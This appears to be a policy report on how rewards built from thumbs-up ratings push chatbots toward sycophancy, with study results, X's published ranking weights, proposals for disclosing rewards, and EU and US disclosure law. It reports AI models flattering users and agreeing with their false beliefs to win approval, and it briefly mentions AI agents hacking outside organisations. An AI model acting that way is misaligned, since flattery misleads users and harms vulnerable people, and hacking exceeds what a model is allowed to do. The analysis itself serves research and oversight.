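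At a weight of 1, the worked example's invented gap of 1.5 raised agreement with false beliefs from 13.6% to 41.4%. The estimated gaps would raise it less, to 18.4% for a gap of 0.36 and 31.3% for a gap of 1.06. The second figure is slightly above the model's rate before any reinforcement learning. An average over all claims could therefore look reassuring even if the reward did real damage in moral and personal disputes.

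Chatbot Arena most resembles a thumbs button because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. Its large gap on invalid moral and interpersonal claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that rewards favour sycophancy more when the raters are the users themselves. But across all claims, its gap is almost the same as that of HH-RLHF, whose workers only imagined being the user, so the conjecture is far from proven.

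The preference for validation was also stronger when users had signalled that they weren't open to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the margin between more and less agreeable responses grew from 7.8 percentage points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. These differences suggest that a developer can't assume the gap measured among another company's users will hold for its own.

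### Sycophancy without user ratings

If people's preferences lean only slightly toward agreement, other parts of training may explain much of the sycophancy in chatbots. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. They tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

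The models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training on preferred and rejected responses. When SmolLM3 answered requests for advice, it emotionally validated the user in 80.9% of coherent responses after supervised fine-tuning and in 75.6% after preference training. People answering the same questions did so 19.3% of the time. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

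Fine-tuning also used more examples than the preference stage, about 43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 times for OLMo 3 and seven times for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training examples produced it. In all three families, the four datasets that produced this pattern most strongly came from fine-tuning.

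This is strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic without any reward for user approval, but the preference stage may still contribute. After that stage, OLMo 3 validated people who described a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be at fault 87.6% of the time, up from 74.0% (about 2.5 times the odds). The same stage made OLMo 3 less likely to accept those people's framing of the dispute, so the effects were mixed even within one model.

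Percentage points can also understate the effect of later training stages, because a model that already agrees with users most of the time has little room to rise, however strongly a reward favours agreement. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 72.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 84.8% after it and 92.0% after the preference stage. Fine-tuning added 12.7 points and the preference stage added 7.2, but each roughly doubled the odds of agreement.

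The main reason for caution is that none of the three models learned from thumbs ratings in a product. SmolLM3's preference data includes pairs of responses, one from a large Qwen model and one from a much smaller one. Training on these pairs teaches a model to sound like the larger Qwen model, which has little to do with what users like. Many of the fine-tuning examples came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning may have come from training on human approval at another company.

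They argue that developers' choices of training data are more to blame than users' preferences. That may be fair for the models they studied, but using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward is also a developer's choice.

#### Where the two papers agree and differ

Both papers find that preferred responses tend toward agreement. Yang and colleagues found that internal activity was more sycophantic on average for preferred responses than for rejected ones in all three families. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the tendency in people's votes. Both papers conclude that it is too weak or too inconsistent to fully explain sycophancy.

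Yang and colleagues disagree with Bhattacharjee and colleagues about what counts as sycophantic. A warm reply to someone in distress adds to SmolLM3's 80.9% whether or not warmth was called for, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues would count only validation that the user's claim didn't deserve. Part of what Yang and colleagues trace to fine-tuning may therefore be ordinary kindness. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's votes without training a model on them, so they can't tell how much sycophancy such training would produce.

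The papers also point to causes of sycophancy other than human preferences. Yang and colleagues blame fine-tuning data, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges shows that scoring instructions can cause it too. Claude wrote those instructions from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, yet the instructions for "social harmony" favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

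Rewards that a program can check don't necessarily prevent flattery either. The rate at which OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions rose most in its final training stage, which used such rewards, from 81.8% to 93.5%. If OpenAI's primary reward mainly checked correctness, as some commentators have assumed, it may have done little to limit agreement with users on matters of opinion.

Memory can add to the problem after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The profile increased such agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The experiment suggests that memory could have the broad effect that OpenAI had no evidence of, but it used invented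 users and tidy profiles rather than the fragments of information that a real memory feature collects.

### How much noise in the ratings matters

Some clicks are slips, jokes or attempts to mislead the developer. Errors unrelated to the response weaken the preference for agreement without reversing it. Suppose users prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, but one rating in five is reversed at random. The agreeing response will then appear to win 56% of the time, and the reward gap will shrink from 0.41 to 0.24. This offers little protection, because the errors also shrink other differences in reward, and a developer who rescales the scores to a standard spread will restore much of the gap.

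Errors that depend on the response are more serious, because collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. If users share a false belief, more ratings will measure their approval more precisely but won't show whether the response is accurate. The people who leave ratings can also change over time, so a gap that a developer measured a year ago may be out of date. In Anthropic's feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model, the users or the kind of people leaving feedback had changed.

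Because feedback is rare, measuring the gap from clicks alone also takes a lot of data. With about a million prompts per version, Meta could barely detect a 10% change in hearts. If one message in 100 expressed a false belief, measuring those messages with the same precision would take about 100 million prompts per version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, but outside researchers couldn't. Comparing the reward model's scores for prepared responses is much easier because it requires no new clicks, but only the developer has the reward model.

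### What to assume about an undisclosed thumbs reward

When a developer says only that it trains on thumbs ratings, readers can reasonably assume that the reward makes the model warmer. They can also reasonably assume that it favours agreement when people ask for advice about personal conflicts, since the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and the votes in Chatbot Arena both suggest this. It is uncertain whether the reward favours agreement on plain factual questions, because users want correct answers but can't reward a correction they don't believe.

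The three open models became sycophantic without a thumbs reward, so that reward may not be the main source of a chatbot's sycophancy, and removing it may not solve the problem. Outsiders also can't infer the size of the reward's effect from public data, because the estimated gaps range from slightly negative to about 1, depending on who was choosing and what they had asked.

The developer could narrow this down with four measurements on its own data:

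1. **The gap.** Take real prompts in which users express a false belief, write agreeing and correcting responses that are equally warm and equally long, and compare their thumbs scores. Matching the tone matters because the reward may favour friendliness more than agreement. The developer should report moral and personal disputes separately from factual questions, and include the highest scores as well as the averages.
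2. **The starting point.** Measure how often the model agrees with the same beliefs just before reinforcement learning, so that the thumbs reward isn't blamed for sycophancy that came from fine-tuning.
3. **The effect of training.** Train the model with and without the thumbs reward, keeping everything else the same, and test both versions with a grader that supplied none of the rewards. Meta's three versions would have been ideal for this.
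4. **The effect on vulnerable users.** Repeat the test with users who seem isolated, distressed or unwilling to hear disagreement, and report the results separately. If 2% of users received harmful flattery every time and the rest never did, the average rate would be only 2%.

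## What a fuller disclosure should contain

If a developer published the four measurements above, readers would learn most of what they want to know, which is whether the thumbs reward makes the model more sycophantic and by how much. They would also need a description of the reward to interpret the measurements, and a record of when the reward changed. The table lists nine items a fuller disclosure could contain, roughly in order of how much detail the developer would have to provide.

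| Item | Question it lets an outsider answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User signals that enter the reward | Does the developer train on thumbs, return visits or something else? | How much does each signal matter? |
| Whose ratings they are, and how the developer filters them | Do the raters resemble the people who use the chatbot? | Do these raters prefer agreement? |
| How ratings become a score | What does a high score mean, and what happens to unrated responses? | Which responses get high scores? |
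| List of reward components | What else in the reward could counteract user approval? | Does it counteract it strongly enough? |
| Weights, with the scale and spread of each component | How much influence could each component have? | Does that influence favour agreement or correction? |
| Reward gaps on a published test set | Does a component score agreement with false beliefs above correction? | How much did training change the model? |
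| Ablations | How much more sycophantic did a component make this model? | Why did it have that effect, and would it have it again? |
| Log of changes between updates | What changed just before the model's behaviour did? | Which of the changes was responsible? |
| Access to the reward model | What does the reward favour in cases the developer never tested? | How did the developer use the reward in training? |

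### Signals, raters and components

A list of signals is most useful when it is complete, because readers can then tell which signals the company doesn't use. When Twitter published the signals behind its feed in 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that the company apparently didn't predict how long users would pause on a tweet. He was glad, because people pause on trashy posts that they would never share. A chatbot developer could state just as briefly whether return visits, copied answers or requests for a new answer count towards its reward. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would be much easier to judge if the company had disclosed this.

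The entry on raters should give the number of ratings, the number of people who left them, and the kinds of conversation they came from. If conversations about relationships make up 5% of a chatbot's traffic but 30% of its ratings, readers could expect the reward to reflect what people want from a confidant, even in conversations about unrelated subjects such as tax. The developer should also explain which ratings it throws away and what it does with responses that nobody rated.

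The developer should say whether the score is a probability, a log-odds or something else, since that affects its scale. The list of components should include anything that alters the total afterwards, such as a cap, a length penalty or a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### What X's published weights revealed

No chatbot company is known to have published the weight of a feedback reward for a model it has released. The closest precedent is from Twitter (now X), which released much of the code behind its "For You" feed in March 2023. To rank a tweet for a user, the system predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, much as a chatbot developer might combine reward components.

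Narayanan considered this formula the most important thing in the release, although the weights weren't in the code. Twitter adjusted them often, so it kept them in a separate file that it also had to publish. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, cited a calculation that a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter edited the file soon after releasing it, which may explain why the two figures differ.

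In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, this time without the weights. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the company said it had left them out "for security reasons". X published the weights again on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for reporting the post. The code also contains adjustments that the weights don't show, such as multiplying a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author.

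Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reports that X said the August release was meant to let people find out for themselves whether the system is fair and "why they see particular content". The releases have only partly achieved this. Narayanan could tell from the 2023 weights that negative feedback counted heavily, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. But he warned that this didn't mean two to four times the audience, because a tweet's reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to them. Only Twitter could measure the effect, by testing the feed with and without the boost.

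Li and Gao tested whether X's published formula helped posts that linked to unreliable websites. They didn't have X's trained ranking model, so they had to train their own on public posts about the 2024 US election and then simulate how posts would spread. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 74.3% increased the advantage of the low-credibility posts. Changing the formula itself, so that a post's other reactions counted in full only if it had enough predicted replies or quotes, worked better than changing the weights. Even setting the weights on likes and retweets to zero achieved only 6.9% as much improvement.

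Li and Gao also tested the weights that X adopted in 2026. In their simulation, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one, even though X had cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. The real effect could be larger, since the predictions came from their model rather than X's. Still, their work shows that outsiders can learn something from a published formula, possibly including how little its weights matter.

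Outsiders can't determine from the published weights why a particular user saw a particular post. They would also need the trained model and data about the user, which Twitter withheld to protect privacy. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that the January 2026 release had the same problem because it included code to run the system but not the model. The August release is more practical to experiment with. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker outside the company, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov notes that X supplies synthetic data for such experiments, but synthetic data won't show how real users behave.

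Researchers have learned more about the feed's effects by studying the feed itself. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 715 X users about their values and compared their feed of posts from accounts they followed with the feed chosen by the algorithm. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithm's feed. In another 2026 study, published in *Nature* and summarised by Nature Asia (2026), researchers switched users between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and concluded that the algorithm can shape political attitudes. They found that it showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, which nobody could have worked out from the weight it gives a reply.

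Researchers can study the effect of X's algorithm because users can choose a feed without it, but ChatGPT users have no option to use a model trained without the thumbs reward. Outsiders can measure how sycophantic a chatbot is, but only the developer can train the second version needed to measure how much of the sycophancy comes from the reward.

### Why weights alone are the weakest numbers

The weights X published in August multiply the probability that a user will do something, such as like or report a post. People quickly applied them to individual likes and reports instead, and concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes, because 234 ÷ 0.5 = 468. The day after publishing the weights, X added a note explaining the mistake. Users are on average more than 1,000 times less likely to report a post than to like it. If the average probability of a like is p, likes add 0.5 × p to the score,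 and reports subtract less than 234 × p/1,000 = 0.234 × p. On average, then, reports count for less than half as much as likes. In the days after the correction, Social Media Today still told brands that a copied link was worth about 20 points and a like 0.5.

Readers could make the same mistake with a chatbot's reward weights, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Publishing the average and spread of each component's scores would largely prevent this. If scores for responses to the same prompt vary by about 0.1 on the thumbs reward and about 2 on the primary reward, readers can see that the thumbs reward has little influence at equal weights.

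Even if a company published the weight, scale and spread of its thumbs reward, readers wouldn't know what the reward favoured. Two companies could publish identical figures although one company's users reward flattery, which would make its model more sycophantic, and the other's reward being corrected, which would make its model less so. Readers could use a reward gap to distinguish the two cases and an ablation to see how the reward had changed the model.

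### What developers could publish while keeping weights secret

A developer can measure and report a reward gap by scoring prepared responses, without disclosing the reward's weight in training. Shapira and colleagues did this for public reward models and reported the share of prompts on which each model scored agreement above correction. OpenAI published a similar figure in its goblin audit without giving a weight, and readers still learned which reward was encouraging the habit. OpenAI could also publish how often a reward based on thumbs ratings scores agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it.

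The share of prompts doesn't depend on the reward's scale, but it hides the size of the gaps. A developer that wanted to convey the size could publish

β × weight × gap

for each component. In the simplified calculation, this is the amount that the component adds to the log-odds of agreement. In the worked example, where β is 1, a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 1.5 adds 0.75, so it multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.75 ≈ 2.1. The primary reward multiplies them by e^−1 ≈ 0.37. Changing the units of the scores doesn't alter either result. A competitor couldn't recover the weight from the product, because many combinations of weight, gap and optimization pressure give the same number.

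Publishing an ablation reveals even less about the training recipe. In the same example, the developer could report that its model agrees with false beliefs 25.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for an otherwise identical model trained without thumbs feedback. This comparison is easy to understand and includes the effects of anything the simplified formula leaves out. Its main drawback is the cost of a second training run, though the developer could use a smaller model for the comparison if it disclosed that.

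OpenAI might have needed only three more training runs to test every combination of the three changes it named in the April 2025 update. There are eight combinations, and the company presumably already had five: the old model, the final one, and a version with each change alone. The other three each have two of the changes. Testing the unnamed changes as well would have taken more runs.

### The form completed for April 2025

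The next table applies the nine items to the withdrawn GPT-4o update, using OpenAI's two posts. Quotation marks show the company's own words.

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| User signals that enter the reward | "thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT" |
| Whose ratings, and how filtered | ChatGPT users'; otherwise not disclosed |
| How ratings become a score | Not disclosed |
| List of reward components | "an additional reward signal based on user feedback" and "our primary reward signal"; otherwise not disclosed |
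| Weights, with scale and spread | Not disclosed |
| Reward gaps on a published test set | Not disclosed; user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" |
| Ablations | Not disclosed; each change "had looked beneficial individually" |
| Log of changes | "user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others"; otherwise not disclosed |
| Access to the reward model | Not disclosed |

OpenAI answered only the first item clearly and gave no numbers for any of them. Meta's paper on heart reactions covers much more of the list, including the weights and an ablation, but it doesn't report reward gaps either.

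OpenAI acknowledged one of these gaps, writing that its release notes "didn't have enough information" about the changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. That is less than a log of changes, because a list of limitations might warn users that a model can be too agreeable but wouldn't tell them that the developer had just added a reward for user approval.

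### Which entries would separate bias from dilution

OpenAI suggested that the thumbs reward's scores may have favoured agreeable responses, or that adding the reward may have diluted the primary one. OpenAI could have fixed dilution by restoring the primary reward's influence while keeping the thumbs reward. But if the thumbs scores favoured agreement, that fix could have left the model sycophantic on any prompts where the primary reward was weak.

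The most useful entry would have been the thumbs reward's gap. A gap near zero would have ruled out bias on the prompts tested. A clearly positive gap would have shown bias, but dilution might still have made things worse. To check for dilution, readers would also have needed the weights and spreads before and after the update, and a statement of whether training rescaled the total reward.

An ordinary ablation wouldn't have been enough, because dilution and a biased thumbs reward can produce the same result. In the earlier dilution example, moving half the total weight to a signal with no gap raised agreement with false beliefs from 13.6% to 20.6%. Agreement also rises to 20.6% if the developer keeps the primary reward's weight at 1 and adds a biased thumbs reward with a gap of 1.5 and a weight of one third. In both cases, removing the thumbs reward and restoring the old weights brings agreement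 back to 13.6%.

A third training run would distinguish the effect of favouring agreement from the effect of diluting the primary reward. The developer would shuffle the thumbs scores at random among the responses. The shuffled scores would have the same spread and weight as the real ones, so they would dilute the primary reward just as much, but they couldn't favour agreement.

| Training run | Agreement if the problem is dilution | Agreement if the problem is bias |
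|---|---|---|
| No thumbs reward | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Shuffled thumbs scores | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Real thumbs scores | 20.6% | 20.6% |

If both problems were present, the result for the shuffled scores would fall in between, and its position would show how much each contributed. Li and Gao used a similar control when they tested their change to X's formula. They built a placebo version that required predicted likes and retweets instead of replies and quotes, to check that their result didn't simply come from adding a requirement.

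A developer with time for only one of these measurements after an incident should probably measure the gap, because that requires no new training run.

### Objections to disclosure

Many of the usual objections to publishing information are weaker against showing it to an assessor. An outside auditor or a government institute can examine material in confidence and publish only its conclusions. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source, post recommendation algorithm completely public") reports that Musk has promised both publication and outside checks. X would release its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to check that the running system matches it.

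#### Trade secrets

Developers argue that competitors could copy what they disclose. OpenAI cited competition as one reason for withholding its training method from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

A company has a reasonable argument for keeping its reward model private, since building one takes data that competitors don't have. The argument is much less convincing for the weights it gives to each signal. If a rival learned that OpenAI multiplied its thumbs score by 0.3, it couldn't do much with that number without the model that produces the score. The list of signals might be worth more to a rival, because it could reveal that some overlooked user behaviour makes good training data. But users also need that list most to understand how a company uses their clicks. Narayanan argues that social media platforms should treat their input signals and their definition of engagement as an essential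 part of transparency, and that they can publish these without the code.

Gaps and ablations mainly describe how the finished product behaves, so publishing them seems unlikely to help anyone copy it. Publishing them could embarrass a company, but that is different from giving away a trade secret.

#### Users gaming the ratings

X cited security as its reason for withholding the weights in January 2026. In 2023, Twitter withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts because it worried that people would use the code to game the system. Narayanan acknowledges the risk but doesn't think it rules out transparency, because platforms can detect manipulation and design rankings that are harder to manipulate.

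In X's August release, for example, the system counts negative reactions only if the post reached the user through the home feed, as Antipov explains, so a group that shares a link in a chat and mass-reports the post shouldn't have the same effect. X published this rule along with the weights it had called too sensitive seven months earlier.

Chatbot users have less to gain from manipulating ratings than people who post on X. Someone who posts on X can benefit from a higher ranking within minutes, while someone who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's response can only hope to influence a future model. A political campaign or a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products might still try. They already know that ratings can affect training, so the most useful information to them would be the exact rules for discarding suspicious ratings. A developer could publish the purpose of its filters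 and the share of ratings they remove, and show the rules only to an assessor.

#### The privacy of rated chats

Twitter couldn't release its trained models or their data without violating users' privacy, according to Narayanan. The problem is at least as serious for chatbots, because people talk to them about their health and their marriages.

Most of the nine items don't require publishing conversations. A developer can measure gaps using prompts written for the purpose, or real ones that it has thoroughly rewritten. Weights, average scores and ablation results are single numbers that combine data from many people. A developer describing its raters should avoid reporting on very small groups.

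The reward model is harder to disclose. An assessor could submit test responses to it on the developer's own computers and receive only the scores, without downloading the model or reading the conversations. Mohsen Foroughifar, of Carnegie Mellon University, told Engadget that he would want to see the training data behind X's model, because biased data could make the model biased regardless of what else its design took into account. A thumbs reward could have the same problem, but an assessor could test the scores first and ask for samples of the data only if something looked wrong.

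#### Weights that change all the time

Narayanan observed that platforms often adjust their weights, so a published table is useful only while the company keeps it current. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in 2023 to keep its published weights up to date, but Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X hadn't done so. That month he promised a new release every four weeks, with notes to help people "understand what changed", according to PPC Land (2026), but the weights took another seven months to appear.

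This objection is weaker for chatbots. Engineers can change a feed's weights at any moment, with immediate effect, whereas a reward affects a chatbot only through training. Once a company has finished training a model, the reward weights it used for that model no longer change. OpenAI may experiment with new rewards every week, but it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the May 2025 post, so a log with one entry for each update would have been short. If the developer changed a weight partway through training, the entry could give the dates or the number of steps for each value.

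The objection does apply to ChatGPT's router, which OpenAI said it trained continuously. For the router, a monthly snapshot would be more realistic than a record of every change.

#### False confidence in a number

Some researchers worry that partial disclosure can be worse than none. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X's releases create a "pretense" of transparency because they suggest that people could use them to audit the company, which isn't possible. Robison (2023) reports in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* that critics made a similar complaint about the 2023 release. One called it "completely dishonest" because it lacked vital data.

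People drew unjustified conclusions from X's code. After the January release, a post with advice on getting more views was viewed more than 350,000 times, and Thickstun said that such advice couldn't possibly follow from what X had published. Experts can make mistakes too. Lazzaroni told Engadget that the 2023 system had counted actual likes and replies, when it had used predictions, as the new one does.

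Thickstun's concern is a good reason not to accept a list of weights as full disclosure, and to watch for gaps in what a developer publishes. A developer could choose a test set on which its reward performs well, or publish an average that hides a few flattering responses with extremely high scores. Publishing the test prompts and the full range of scores would make both problems easier to spot, and outsiders could suggest prompts the developer left out.

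Withholding reward weights doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about them. OpenAI published no weights in 2025, but lawyers and former officials still wrote that it had adjusted or increased them. When people misread X's weight for reports, X corrected them within a day by explaining that reports are relatively rare. A chatbot developer could include that kind of context from the start by printing each weight beside the component's typical contribution to the total reward.

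## What the law obliges developers to disclose

Nearly everything the public knows about feedback rewards comes from documents that developers chose to publish. The law requires some disclosure, but mostly about training data and catastrophic risks. The EU rule that comes closest to covering rewards only lets regulators request information from developers, and regulators must keep that information confidential.

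### The summary that OpenAI had to publish

The EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template from the European Commission. OpenAI completed the template for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, the day before it released the model there.

The section on user data has two yes-or-no questions. OpenAI answered "No" to whether it had trained on data from users' interactions with "the AI model", and "Yes" to whether it had trained on data from its other services or products, naming ChatGPT and Codex as examples.

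These answers are consistent if "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra itself, but they seem contradictory if it means any OpenAI model, because anyone who talks to ChatGPT is talking to one. OpenAI had collected Astra's latest training data by 6 August, four weeks before the release, so the conversations used to train it would have been with earlier models, unless OpenAI included conversations from tests with users before launch. OpenAI doesn't explain its answers, but this reading fits the dates and the wording of the question.

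The "No" could soon be out of date, because OpenAI might train later releases of Astra on conversations with the first. OpenAI wrote that its disclosures about the types and quantities of training data also apply to those later releases. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission tells companies that keep training a model on new data to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it significantly.

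#### No question about ratings

Neither answer shows whether OpenAI trained on thumbs ratings. For the template's question about what kind of user data the company used, OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio but not "other". That doesn't rule out ratings, because a company could regard a thumbs-down as a label on text instead of a separate kind of data.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should cover every stage of training, including post-training. But the template mentions reinforcement learning only as a source of data. AI feedback belongs under synthetic data, and "human generated data through reinforcement learning" belongs under other sources, along with data labelled by hired workers. A developer could plausibly report user ratings under other sources or under user data. Under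 other sources, OpenAI mentioned only data created by the company, its vendors and experienced professionals. The template does not require developers to explain what behaviour they rewarded.

The Commission deliberately limited the template, asking for only "minimal information" about user data, and says it has kept confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and a reward weight wouldn't help a novelist find out whether a company had copied her books. However, the Commission also hopes the summaries will help users understand how companies have used their data. A question about ratings would serve that purpose, and a company could answer it without revealing any reward weights.

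OpenAI's summary contains one indirect clue about rewards: the company generated synthetic training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If a reward based on thumbs ratings had made any of those models more flattering, Astra could have picked up the habit from their responses without being trained on such a reward itself. GPT-5.5 may have picked up its habit of mentioning goblins in the same way.

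The summary requirement has not yet led to any disclosure about the April 2025 update. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, as GPT-4o was.

### The documentation that regulators can request

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, and this requirement comes much closer to covering rewards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Reinforcement learning optimises for the reward, so an honest description of a model trained on thumbs ratings should mention user approval.

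The developer must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". A regulator might argue that this includes reward weights, although engineers normally use "parameters" for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Other items concern data, including how many examples the developer used, how it selected them and how it checked them for bias. If these items were applied to ratings, a regulator would learn much about who rated the responses and what the developer filtered out.

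For models with *systemic risk*, a category meant for the most capable models, the documentation must also include, where applicable, a detailed description of how the developer adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning".

Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 mostly delayed rules for high-risk uses and banned some further practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 53* still requires both the public summary and the technical documentation. Developers of openly released models don't need to keep the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

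| EU document | Who can see it | What it covers about user data | Does it cover what the model is optimised for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Whether the developer used it, from which products, and in what form | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Type and source of data, and how the developer curated it | No |
| Technical documentation | EU and national regulators, on request | The same, plus the amount of data and how the developer obtained it | Yes |

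#### How much detail is enough?

Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI has signed. The code includes a form for the technical documentation, where developers should describe the training stages, the methods and what the model is designed to optimise for in about 400 words.

The sample answer describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to align it with human values and make it more useful. It doesn't specify whether the preferences came from hired raters or users, and it mentions no other reward. A developer that followed this example closely would tell regulators less about its rewards than OpenAI told the public in May 2025.

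The code's record-keeping rules could be more useful. Companies that sign the code must revise their documentation when they update a model in relevant ways, and keep the old versions for ten years after the model's release. If a developer now made a change like the April 2025 update, a regulator could compare the developer's descriptions of the training before and after. The comparison would show the new reward only if the developer considered it a relevant change and described it in enough detail.

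The European Commission's *Annex 12* entitles companies that build products on a model to information such as its inputs, outputs and training data, but not to the description of what it is optimised for. Under the code, they can also request anything else they need to understand the model's limitations, normally with an answer within 14 days. The maker of a counselling app could reasonably argue that a tendency to flatter is such a limitation. But the model's developer might be able to satisfy the request with test results, without describing the reward that caused the tendency.

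#### Has anyone asked about rewards?

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation for its own work or on behalf of national regulators. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Regulators must protect trade secrets in what they receive.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques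 de sécurité*, "EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen didn't mention rewards. The AI Office could have included a question about them, but it seems to have been occupied with other matters. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the main news.

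Euractiv notes that the AI Office can fine companies that fail to answer its questions, evaluate models itself and require specific changes. It could use these powers to investigate a feedback reward. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use if a company's documentation left out an important reward. To keep up with technology, the Commission can also amend Annex XI without a new law. It could use that power to ask explicitly for reward components and weights, though the answers would still go only to regulators.

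### State laws on frontier AI

The main US state laws on advanced AI require developers to publish more about safety, but their definitions of safety mostly leave out sycophancy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties under it. When they release a new model, they must publish its release date, intended uses, supported languages and restrictions, and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mentions reinforcement learning only to count its computing power towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so developers don't have to disclose what they rewarded.

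A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done something specific, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in thousands of separate users wouldn't normally meet this definition, however much harm it did in total.

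SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or how a large developer follows its published safety framework. If a company falsely said it had removed a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, though general consumer protection law might. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

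California's AB 2013, in force since the same month, comes closer to covering thumbs data. It requires developers to publish documentation about the data they used to train generative AI. The duty extends to systems released since the beginning of 2022, according to CalMatters' entry on SB 53. The documentation must describe the types of data points in the training datasets and, where a dataset has labels, the types of labels. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down are labels in the ordinary sense.

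Under AB 2013, a developer that trained its chatbot directly on rated responses should have to mention the ratings. A developer that used the ratings only to train a reward model could argue that the duty doesn't apply, because the reward model isn't the chatbot. That would be a narrow reading, since the ratings would still influence the chatbot's training. Even on the broadest reading, the law covers the data and not the weight that the developer gave to the resulting reward.

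New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. Like SB 53, it focuses on severe harm, so it is unlikely to require developers to disclose an ordinary feedback reward.

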